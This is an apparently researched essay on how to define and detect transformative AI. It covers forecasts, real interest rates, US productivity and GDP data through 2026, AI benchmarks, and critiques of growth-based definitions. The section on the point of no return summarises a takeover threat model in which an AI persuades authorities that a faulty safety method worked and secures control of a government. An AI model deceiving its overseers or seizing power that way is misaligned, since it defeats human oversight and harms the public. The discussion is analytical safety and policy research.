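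The result shows that the economists in the survey disagree mainly about economics. It doesn't show why they disagree with Amodei or Aschenbrenner, whose views few respondents shared. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people who both imagined the rapid scenario might have pictured rather different machines. Their result still counts against the strong version of Cunningham's claim, because the economists were told to assume extremely capable AI and most still forecast growth below 5%.

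### Forecasts with dates

The best-known forecasts of advanced AI concern different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Who made it | What it concerns | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI, by his detailed definition | At least 10% within 20 years |
| 2020 | Cotra | Being able to afford the computing power to train a transformative model | About 50% by 2050 |
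| 2022 | Cotra | AI that could make growth ten times as fast | Median of about 2040 |
| Published in 2024 | 2,778 AI researchers | AI that outperforms people at all tasks | Median of 2047 |
| October 2025 | Metaculus users | AGI | Median of October 2033 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus users | Transformative AI | Median of September 2043 |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | Ability: the rapid scenario | 14% by the end of 2030 |
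| October 2025 to February 2026 | The same economists | Growth of US GDP | 2.5% a year in the late 2040s |
| August 2026 | US adults, with their answers put into Korinek and colleagues' model | Level of US GDP | 8.6% higher by 2030 than without AI |

Karnofsky's twenty years end in 2036, so it is too early to tell whether he was right to worry about a 10% chance. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra moved her median about ten years earlier, mainly because she came to think that less general AI might be enough. The 2047 forecast comes closest to full automation, but it is about what AI could do, not how many jobs employers would automate.

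Expectations about AI's abilities may have risen again while the survey was running. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked similar questions in February 2026. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with a median of 10% in the survey. The panel included different people, which may explain some of the gap. (The survey's average of 14% is higher than its median because a few economists gave much larger numbers.)

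Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median economist expected growth of 3.0% a year for 2025 to 2029, slightly below the survey's 3.3%. Computer scientists on the panel expected 5.0%.

### What do interest rates imply?

Financial markets offer another way to find out what people expect, because investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. (Halperin later helped write the 2026 survey.)

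People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, since an extra dollar will matter less later. They would rather borrow and spend, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) argues formally that good and bad transformations would both raise rates.

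A simple version of the standard equation is:

r = ρ + θg + x

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, or how much people prefer to have things now.
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person.
- θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer.
- x is the chance of extinction each year.

The interest rate is 3% when ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction. It would be 31% if everyone were certain that growth would be 30%.

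When Chow and colleagues wrote their essay, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that investors might be right to think transformative AI unlikely in that time, or might be badly underestimating it.

Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certainty about transformative AI than against a modest probability of it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that, by the time a 30-year bond matures, its owner will be dead or so rich that the payment hardly matters. The bond is then worth about 10% less today, which adds only about 0.4 percentage points to its yearly interest rate.

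| Chance of transformation or extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Many other things can move interest rates by 0.4 percentage points, so a 10% chance of transformative AI could easily go unnoticed in a 30-year rate. The effect on the rate would be even smaller if the transformation had only just begun when the bond matured.

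The argument also depends on what transformative AI would let people buy. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brings more of what people already have, an extra dollar will mean less to them later. But if it brings new things, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, people might save more now to make sure they can afford them.

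People who expect transformative AI might also save to own a larger share of the future economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. They accept lower returns from productive capital because wealth also has strategic value. Even so, expecting transformative AI could push interest rates up considerably, well before any breakthrough.

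Markets could also be wrong. An investor who expects very fast growth in 2045 could borrow for 30 years at today's rates, but might have to wait a long time for other investors to agree. An investor who expects extinction could not collect a profit afterward, but could borrow and spend the money beforehand.

Real rates have risen a good deal since the essay. In July 2026, the US Treasury sold 10-year inflation-protected bonds at a yield of 2.438%, the highest at such an auction since 2008, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the yield on these bonds rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% ten days later. Lange's *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (2026) put it at 2.95% in early December. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) found in September that real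 rates, rather than inflation, accounted for most of the rise in ordinary 10-year rates since February.

If beliefs about AI caused the whole half-point increase in interest rates since July, that would mean investors had raised their estimated chance of a transformation or extinction within ten years by about 5 percentage points. But government borrowing or central bank policy could have caused the increase instead. So could the AI boom itself, because companies borrowing heavily to build data centres push up interest rates even if lenders expect only ordinary growth.

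## Has transformative AI arrived by the end of 2026?

By the end of 2026, AI had not met any definition of transformative AI that requires much faster economic growth. It is harder to rule out that AI had met the definitions based on ability, because nobody has run some of the tests they require. The growth figures also need careful reading, because building data centres for the AI boom raises output whether or not they later prove useful.

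### Output and productivity

The latest US figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly series, *Total Factor Productivity*.

| Measure | Latest growth | For comparison |
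| --- | --- | --- |
| GDP | 4.3% annualised, July to September 2026 | 2.2% in the previous quarter |
| Labour productivity (output per hour) | 2.4% in the year to July–September 2026 | 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, 2.2% since 1947 |
| TFP, annual series | 0.8% in 2025 | 1.5% in 2024, 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025 |
| TFP, quarterly series | 1.1% in the year to April–June 2026 | −0.4% after adjusting for how intensively people and machines worked |

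An annualised rate is how much the economy would grow if one quarter's pace lasted a year. The economy actually grew by about 1.1% between July and September. Quarterly rates are erratic. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts rates from 0.1% to 4% during 2025. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports an estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026.

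Even a full year of 4.3% growth would only slightly exceed the average of the post-war boom, and it would be a seventh of Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. His threshold applies to the world economy, which has recently grown by about 3% a year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues set their threshold at 3 to 5 times the historical average for TFP growth. If that average is 0.9% a year, the threshold is 2.7% to 4.5%. TFP growth in 2025 was slightly below the average.

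The adjusted quarterly figure, a fall of 0.4%, looks worse still. The San Francisco Fed subtracts the extra output that comes from staff working harder and machines running for longer, because it doesn't reflect better technology. The fall probably doesn't mean that American businesses became worse at what they do. The series is noisy, with annualised rates ranging from −2.19% to 2.35% in a single year, and it ends before the strong third quarter.

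### Building data centres and benefiting from them

Investment was one of the main contributors to third-quarter growth, and Brown attributes part of the upward revision to AI construction and software. Spending on AI is therefore already raising US output, but it can do this without bringing the economy closer to the TFP threshold.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Statisticians add the $10 billion to investment and subtract the $6 billion as imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion. TFP need not change, because the builders and electricians may produce no more with the same time and equipment than they would have by building a warehouse.

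The finished data centre then counts as capital. Suppose many such projects increase the country's capital by 5%, and capital has a weight of 40% in production. Output should rise by about 2% from the added capital alone. If it rises by 3%, the extra percentage point is TFP growth, and only that part counts towards the threshold.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics splits labour productivity growth in a similar way. Of the 2.2% growth in 2025, 0.9 percentage points came from more capital per hour, 0.4 points from changes in workers' education and experience, and 0.8 points from TFP (the parts don't sum to 2.2 because of rounding). Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, finds that capital's contribution tripled from 0.3 points a year in the 2010s to 0.9 since 2023, while TFP growth improved only modestly.

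Data centres do not explain the whole rise in labour productivity, however. Preliminary figures show that capital grew by 2.7% in 2025, the same as in 2023 and 2024, so the AI boom had not yet made the total stock of capital grow faster. Slow growth in hours worked has also raised capital per hour.

### Brynjolfsson's wager

Erik Brynjolfsson thinks a lasting rise in productivity has probably begun, and he has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon about it. Brynjolfsson wins if US private nonfarm business productivity growth averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, a post by one of Brynjolfsson's business partners.

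Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. The decade's average would fall to 1.8% only if growth dropped to about 0.8% a year for the remaining three and a quarter years.

A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence of transformative AI, though. The bet is on labour productivity, so growth from extra machines counts, and AI doesn't have to be the cause. Almost three of the ten years had passed before ChatGPT came out. The target is also below the 2.2% average since 1947, so Brynjolfsson could win if productivity growth returned to its usual rate.

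His argument for a change rests on the productivity J-curve. In the Financial Times in early 2026, he wrote that revised data for 2025 suggested the economy was moving out of the investment phase and into a "harvest phase". Daniel Rock, who helped develop the J-curve idea, thinks the gains so far probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s. He thinks generative AI is too new to have affected the national figures, which would mean that most of its effect is still to come.

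Sceptics look at the same data and offer other explanations:

- GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from an investment manager, argues that AI construction adds to output but needs little labour. With almost no net hiring in 2025, output per hour was bound to rise.
- The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* raises the possibility of a measurement error. Unauthorised immigrants may be missing from the benchmark data on employment. If statisticians count what these immigrants produce but not all their hours, productivity will look too high.
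- Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, notes that software investment grew by 11.1% a year from 2019 to 2024, yet TFP growth slowed in 2025.
- The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, objects to calling workers more efficient when businesses are using more inputs to produce more output.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimated a 57% chance, based on labour productivity, that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025, but only a 21% chance based on TFP. The two measures also diverged in the mid-1990s, just before the computer and internet boom became obvious. When the bank reran its statistical model using only data up to 1997, the boom was much less clear than it is in hindsight. Slow TFP growth now is therefore weak evidence against a similar boom in the next few years.

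A productivity boom like the one from 1996 to 2004 wouldn't be transformative by the TFP threshold. Labour productivity grew by 3.3% a year in that period, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026), but TFP grew by only 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007 in the annual series.

AI's contribution to TFP is probably too small to detect in these figures, so neither Brynjolfsson nor the sceptics can use them to prove their case. Korinek and colleagues' assumptions for mid-2026 imply that AI has raised TFP by a total of 0.25% to 0.38% so far. TFP growth changed by about twice that much between 2024 and 2025.

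The data are much better at ruling out a very large effect. The J-curve may hide some of the growth, because statisticians miss investments such as retraining staff. But to lift TFP growth from 0.8% to 2.7%, this hidden investment would have to exceed the previous year's total by about 2% of business output, or more than $400 billion, every year.

### How much work can AI do?

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients have paid for, with people judging whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

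This is very fast progress on difficult work, but it doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of jobs, because the index covers only projects that a freelancer can complete remotely. Even if AI could do 41% of all cognitive work in the United States, that would be only about 26% of all work, because cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of workers. Freelance projects may also be easier to automate than other cognitive work, since somebody has already decided what needs doing and written it down.

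A success rate also differs from a share of wages. Suppose AI succeeds on 41 projects worth $200 each and fails on 59 worth $1,000 each. It has completed 41% of the projects but only 12% of the work by value.

Jobs also require repeated success. If a three-month contract consisted of five such projects and each had an independent 41% chance of success, AI would complete all five about 1% of the time. But an agent that is good at one project is probably good at similar ones, so its success rate would be higher than 1% in some jobs and lower in others. An employer who couldn't tell the good work from the bad would have to pay somebody to check it all.

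However, the gap between AI and people is smaller than the gap between 41% and 100%. A second professional with the same skills wouldn't score 100% either, because some of their work would turn out worse than the first professional's.

AI meets Karnofsky's labour test if it can do most full-time jobs or the work that earns over half of all wages. It would probably meet the wage condition first, because much of the world's work is physical but office work generally pays better. A system that could do nearly all office work might account for half of all wages without being able to do physical work. The index gives no sign that AI has reached that point.

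### Employment and adoption

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, businesses would need fewer hours of work to produce the same amount. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.6% and hours by 0.2%. Employers added an average of 63,000 jobs a month that quarter (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). The economy lost jobs in November, but economists dismissed the loss as a blip.

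These figures are compatible with AI replacing some labour, but lower immigration could also explain the slow growth in hours. Labour's share of business output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (Korinek and colleagues' figure of 60% uses a different measure.) Real hourly pay rose by only 0.7% over the year, far less than output per hour. Korinek and colleagues' model predicts that labour's share will fall as AI spreads, but it would also fall if profits rose for other reasons.

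The evidence on adoption suggests that AI does little of the economy's work so far. Korinek and colleagues take as their starting point that people use AI for about 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026. Sytsma cites a study in which AI helped customer-service staff resolve 14% more issues an hour. If AI raised productivity that much on every task it is used for, output per hour across the economy would rise by only 0.2%. Sytsma also cites a study in which AI slowed experienced software developers on complex projects, although they used early-2025 tools that are now well out of date.

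Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. The survey predates the AI agents of 2026, so it probably understates the current benefits.

### Has AI met Karnofsky's research test?

Karnofsky's research test requires AI to develop a world-changing technology without human scientists. The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture don't qualify, because people chose the problems and neither result is a technology that could transform the economy.

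The lung drug rentosertib still depends on doctors and years of trials, and models in Epoch AI's test could not invent a training method as good as a human one. AI in 2026 could do some scientific work better than any human, but there is no public evidence that it could take a major technology from idea to use without scientists.

The research test might also miss how AI is already affecting science, because it excludes breakthroughs that people make with AI's help. Such a breakthrough in 2026 could still meet Karnofsky's rough definition, but nobody would know for years.

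### The verdict on each definition

| Definition | Verdict at the end of 2026 | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky, rough definition | Cannot yet be judged | No such transition is visible, but one could have begun |
| Karnofsky, research test | Not met | Scientists are still necessary |
| Karnofsky, labour test | Probably not met | AI fails most freelance projects, and much work is physical |
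| Karnofsky, AI-centred technology | Cannot yet be judged | Historians would have to decide what drove a transition |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrowly transformative | Probably met | AI has the potential to change mathematics and software irreversibly |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, transformative | Probably met in potential | Generative AI has the features of a general-purpose technology |
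| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, radically transformative | Cannot yet be judged | The definition depends on what AI could eventually do |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues, TFP growth | Not met | TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025 |
| Davidson, explosive growth | Not met | World output grows by about 3% a year |
| Cotra, tenfold growth if people used AI wherever profitable | Probably not met | AI still needs too much human help, though nobody can observe the full-use case |
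| Trammell and Korinek, capital drives growth alone | Not met | Most production still needs people |
| Growiec and Prettner, all economic tasks | Not met | People still do many tasks better |
| Agrawal and colleagues, conference description | Not met | AI does not match the best minds in virtually every field |
| Mann, half of jobs weighted by pay | Probably not met | Nobody has run the test, and AI is unreliable over long projects |
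| Khosla, 80% of tasks in 80% of jobs | Probably not met | The same lack of reliability, and many jobs are physical |

The entry for "transformative" in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense may look generous. Baily and colleagues found substantial evidence that generative AI is spreading widely, prompting further inventions and continuing to improve, which are the three marks of a general-purpose technology. Electricity had them too, but not every general-purpose technology matters as much as electricity, and AI's measured effects are still far smaller than electricity's. Someone who wants to see the effects first would say that AI has not met the definition.

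### Early signs of a change

Growth figures arrive late, so a forecaster should also watch what AI can do and how much people use it. The readings in the last column are rough judgments, based where possible on Korinek and colleagues' scenarios.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from a training method that AI invents, compared with a human method it has not seen | 15% | 100% on several methods, with accurate write-ups |
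| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | As high as a second professional would score, at a lower cost |
| Share of US tasks done with AI | 1.4% in mid-2026 | About 3% by the end of 2027 for the substantial scenario, or 4% for the extreme one |
| Growth in US capital | 2.7% in 2025 | Above the 4.7% average of the 1990s, or above 10% for the extreme scenario |
| Labour's share of US business output | 52.7% | A fall of about 3 points a year while output grows quickly |
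| US TFP growth | 0.8% in 2025 | At least 2.7% for several years |

The first two readings could change within months, since they require only a better model. The share of tasks should rise later, as businesses adopt that model, but the scenarios differ so little by the end of 2027 that only a very accurate survey could distinguish them. Faster growth in capital could come from a bubble in data centres, so it would be stronger evidence of transformative AI if people were also using AI for many more tasks.

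TFP will probably be the last indicator to change, and a single good figure could mislead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* gave a preliminary estimate of 2.1% for labour productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, and the December revision raised it to 2.4%.

Fast TFP growth might not last, even if it had continued for several years. Baily and colleagues point out that the light bulb raised productivity as it spread, but then its direct effect on growth ended. The microscope had a longer effect because it helped scientists make further discoveries. If TFP growth rose while AI remained poor at inventing new methods, AI's effect might be like the light bulb's. There would be more reason to expect the faster growth to continue if AI had also become good at inventing them.

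## Is economic growth the right test?

Growth figures can show whether AI has sped up the economy. Critics of growth-based definitions argue that AI could change the world enormously years before it affects those figures, or without ever affecting them.

### What statisticians leave out of GDP

GDP measures production, and people can become better off without producing more for sale. Simon Kuznets, who made the first official estimates of US national income, warned in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from a measure of national income. Brynjolfsson (2025) quoted the warning in a talk on GDP, but he also co-wrote the definition of transformative AI that depends only on TFP, which economists calculate from GDP.

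Free services are a gap in growth statistics. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Fewer than 4% of users were paying, and household spending accounts record nothing for the rest.

GDP can fall when a free service replaces a paid one. Suppose 1,000 people each pay a lawyer $100 a year to draft simple documents. An AI then offers the same documents free, at almost no cost to its owner. All 1,000 customers switch, and 500 more people, who value the documents at $60 each, start using them.

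- GDP falls by $100,000, because nobody buys the documents any more.
- The original customers save $100,000, which is exactly what the lawyers lose.
- The new users gain documents worth $30,000 to them.

People as a whole are $30,000 better off, even if the lawyers find no other work. If they find work that pays as well as before, GDP only returns to its old level, but people are $130,000 better off. *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2017) calls this "output-saving" technical change, because people get more out of each dollar of income without the economy producing more.

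GDP can also miss improvements in quality. Statisticians often measure a hospital's output by its costs or revenue, so a more accurate diagnosis at the same price may not count as extra output. GDP leaves out unpaid housework too. A restaurant meal adds its full price to GDP, while a home-cooked one adds only the price of the ingredients. GDP would include a family's purchase of a cooking robot but not the robot's cooking, and restaurants would lose sales.

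These gaps would have to be enormous to hide a new industrial revolution. If the value of everything people enjoyed grew by 30% a year for ten years while recorded GDP grew by 2%, the true total would reach about 14 times its starting level and recorded GDP only 1.2 times. The accounts would then miss more than 90% of what people valued. Free software could hardly account for that much while people still paid for housing, transport and medical care.

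A change that large should also show up in measures other than GDP. The trends in all six measures Muehlhauser charted, from life expectancy to energy use, changed sharply after 1800. Coyle and Poquiz point out that economic tables from the steam age, had anyone compiled them, would have shown more and more engines and cotton without showing the factory system. Readers would have missed how work was changing, but could still have seen the remarkable growth in cotton production.

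But the other measures don't solve the timing problem. The gains in life expectancy took many decades to build up, so they are better for confirming a transformation than for detecting one early.

### How new goods can slow growth

Surveys can fill some of the gaps in GDP. One project, GDP-B, asks people how much money they would accept to give up a product, which puts a value on free software. But Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes a problem that would remain even if statisticians measured everything perfectly. (Philip Trammell is the economist who reviewed models of AI and growth with Korinek.)

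The growth rate of an economy is an average of how fast the quantity of each good is growing, weighted by how much people spend on it. Imagine an economy that produces only food, and produces 5% more of it each year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more of their money on music. Once music takes half of all spending, the economy grows by:

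0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 1% = 3% a year

Growth eventually approaches 1%. A ban on string quartets would make the economy grow faster, but people would have no more food than they do now and would lose the music.

AI could have the same effect on a larger scale if it made today's goods abundant and also led to new ones whose output was harder to increase. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) gives an example in which automation doubles the output of one good every year. People devote only 1/67 of their spending to that good, and output of the other good has stopped growing, so GDP grows by 1.5% a year. TFP has the same flaw because it is based on GDP.

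The physicist Jess Riedel replied in a comment that this is essentially the Baumol effect and depends on what people want. Riedel saw little reason to expect productivity gains from AI to change people's spending in stranger ways than earlier gains did. Riedel expected AGI to bring rapid growth as long as some people have unlimited ambitions, such as exploring other galaxies.

Trammell thinks growth about a million times faster than today's is a natural central guess for a fully automated economy, because robots might be able to reproduce at least as fast as octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year. But he gives roughly even odds that growth will never rise much beyond ten times its present rate, which is roughly Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. The disagreement is largely about people's tastes in a world much richer than ours, about which there is very little evidence.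 Fast growth would therefore be a stronger sign of a transformation than slow growth would be that nothing has changed.

### When the outcome can no longer be changed

Growth could also speed up too late to serve as a warning. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people worried about AI should instead forecast the "point of no return", which he defines as the day they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. That could be the day a dangerous system takes power, the day its developers finish training it, or years before that.

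AI speeds up growth only after it gains certain abilities and businesses have had time to use them. Kokotajlo argues that AI may need different abilities, and a different amount of time, to put the outcome beyond anyone's control. Suppose AI that can do most jobs appears in 2032 and takes five years to spread, so growth jumps in 2037. Suppose also that AI that is exceptionally good at strategy and persuasion appears in 2033 and secures lasting control of a major government within a year. Growth would then jump three years after it was too late to change the outcome.

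He gives several reasons why the political route might be shorter:

- **Cost.** A system that costs $1 million a day to run can't replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might gladly pay for its advice.
- **Speed.** Transforming the economy means designing products and building factories. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- **Weak opposition.** An AI might only have to convince the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked, when many respected people already believed it had.
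- **Secrecy.** Rival powers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reached the market.

Regulation could delay growth too, and *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* gives housing and medicine as likely examples.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world growth had not noticeably accelerated. Maddison's estimates show growth roughly doubling after 1500, but only to about 0.3% a year, an increase nobody at the time could have detected. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison.

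Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. In a later note on his own essay, Kokotajlo gives Christiano's reason, which is that AI could shorten product development so much that businesses would have months or years to profit from one generation of systems before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo still thinks the point of no return will probably come before growth accelerates, and that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where it does, though he accepts that it could come afterwards. Even if he is wrong about the likely order, the two seem only loosely linked, so growth would be an unreliable warning.

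Kokotajlo's alternative is difficult to use because nobody can observe it. He concedes that people would probably lose their influence gradually, not on a single day. In his example, it was unclear in the year 1000 which culture would come to dominate the world, and fairly clear by 1700. Even with centuries of hindsight, the point could have fallen anywhere in those 700 years. People would also disagree about which outcomes were bad enough to count, and about whether a future treaty could still prevent them.

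He prefers a vague definition that captures what he cares about to a precise one that doesn't. That is sensible for someone deciding what to work on, but a vague definition doesn't help two people settle a bet. Some of the conditions he cares about are easier to observe, such as whether people have had a chance to learn from smaller AI failures, how many projects are near the frontier, and how seriously the public takes the risk.

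### Power without growth

Losing control to an AI is only one way power could shift before output does. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) defines transformative AI as advanced AI that could radically change "welfare, wealth, or power". Any one of these changes is enough, and only wealth is close to what GDP measures, so AI could meet this definition in a country whose economy never grew any faster.

One of his examples is a government that uses lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere to stay in power without its people's support. Another concerns nuclear deterrence, which works because a country that is attacked can still strike back. If AI could find all of a rival's missile submarines, the rival might no longer be able to do so, and one side might be tempted to attack first. This danger would not show up in GDP until the war began.

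Definitions based on growth alone would exclude such cases, however serious. They would also have excluded nuclear weapons, which had little to do with the post-war boom and would have been no less important if growth had been slower. Under such a definition, AI could change who rules the world and still not count as transformative. Economists who use a growth definition can still study power, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues list geopolitics, decision-making power and human well-being among the subjects of their research agenda.

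The tradeoff is that Dafoe's definition is less precise. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone ask what would count as a "radical" change, and there is no agreed figure for power as there is for growth. Dafoe's comparisons have also changed. In 2018 he wrote of changes comparable to "the nuclear revolution or even the industrial revolution", but in Dafoe (2022) they could exceed both.

War-making capacity is one rough measure of power, but it rises when anyone builds better weapons, so it wouldn't show that one country had gained power over all the others. The share of people living in a democracy is closer to what Dafoe has in mind, but a country might still be counted as a democracy if it kept holding elections after AI had made it impossible for the government to lose.

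Categories can also hide this kind of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place AI surveillance and autonomous weapons at their lowest level, "narrowly transformative". They acknowledge that the effects could be much wider if surveillance made authoritarian rule permanent or autonomous weapons led to an unprecedented war between great powers. Karnofsky's detailed definition avoids this problem by including such AI-centred technologies, provided the resulting transition is large enough.

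### Rules that must apply in advance

People can confirm effects only after they have happened, whichever effects a definition covers. This is a serious problem for a law or a company's safety policy. If a law required safeguards only once AI had raised growth to 10% a year, developers could release a dangerous system and businesses could use it for years without the law applying.

Such rules need thresholds that somebody can check before release. The best kind is a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon. President Biden's 2023 executive order and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, both relied partly on a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. A developer can calculate that in advance, but it measures ability only indirectly, because better methods can produce an equally capable model with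 less computation.

Economic triggers make more sense for economic policies. Legislatures are slow, so Trammell suggests passing some laws early that take effect only when conditions change. One of his examples is a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) that begins to grow if capital's share of income passes 80%. In US business, the share that does not go to labour is now about 47%. People who disagree about the future of AI could support the same law, because it would cost little if workers kept their share.

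A capability threshold can also trigger a policy long before there is much to respond to. In 2025, Trammell was surprised that AI had become so capable while changing so little that matters. Whether it is worse to act too early or too late depends on the policy. If a basic income starts a year late, a government can partly make up for the harm with larger payments, but a safety test that starts a year late may come after an irreversible accident.

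Davidson offers a compromise in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2022. This share can rise even if growth hasn't changed, because it measures what AI could do, but the weighting makes tasks count for more when they matter more to the economy. His best guess was that training an AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that could do 20% of the tasks. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, governments would have four years between the two.

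### What loose use has cost the term

In 2018, Dafoe noted that people were calling AI transformative to mean anything from a new industrial revolution to "the mundane reorganization of industries". He chose a meaning in between, because a broad term would let researchers join the wider conversation about AI, most of which was not about revolutions. It would also keep them alert to major changes that start small, since the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He recognized, however, that a broad term might draw attention away from the largest effects.

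*Beyond the AI Hype*, a Centre for Future Generations report for European policymakers, reviews the competing definitions and adopts Dafoe's because the literature is so unclear. Its list includes criteria much like Karnofsky's, but it describes AI that "would account for" most full-time jobs, whereas Karnofsky asked only whether AI could do them. The list also includes Microsoft's reported $100 billion profit threshold, which was a definition of AGI. A careful reader could conclude that these standards are similar.

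The public uses such language even more loosely. CFG cites a 2024 Ipsos survey in which 50% of respondents said that AI products had already profoundly changed their lives, while only 36% expected AI to improve the economy. If a profound change in people's lives is the test, AI was transformative for half of the respondents before anyone could find its effect in the national accounts. Voters therefore could not tell whether a politician who promises to prepare for "transformative AI" means better chatbots in government offices or an economy that doubles every three years.

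### Choosing a definition for a purpose

For economic planning, it is right to define advanced AI by its effects. A finance ministry needs to know how much tax it will collect and how many people will need support, and AI that nobody uses changes neither. But growth alone doesn't tell a ministry enough. In one model that Agrawal and colleagues describe, labour's share of income falls towards zero even though people still have some economic role, so a government could no longer rely on taxing wages. A ministry should therefore plan for several combinations of growth and labour's share, starting with growth well below 30%, since much smaller changes could upset a budget.

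For **safety preparation**, a definition should describe what AI can do, and planners should choose which abilities to include based on how they might affect power and welfare. Dafoe's list of strategic abilities includes persuasion, cyber-operations, military strategy and AI research. These abilities are better for an early test than the share of jobs AI can do, because a system could be dangerous in one of them even if it were useless in most offices. The point of no return is still a valuable reminder to act early, although no safety rule can refer to it directly.

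Few questions suit public forecasting better than one about world GDP with a stated threshold, because strangers can agree on the answer. Forecasters should say that the question is about growth, so that nobody takes a low probability as a forecast that AI will change little. A question about energy use could reveal some changes that don't show up in GDP, and Trammell recommends energy as a measure of how fast civilisation is using up its resources. People who worry more about power than growth could ask whether, by a certain date, a nuclear-armed state will publicly authorise an AI system to launch weapons without human approval. That question would cover only a small part of what Dafoe and Kokotajlo have in mind, but people could settle it without waiting for historians to judge.
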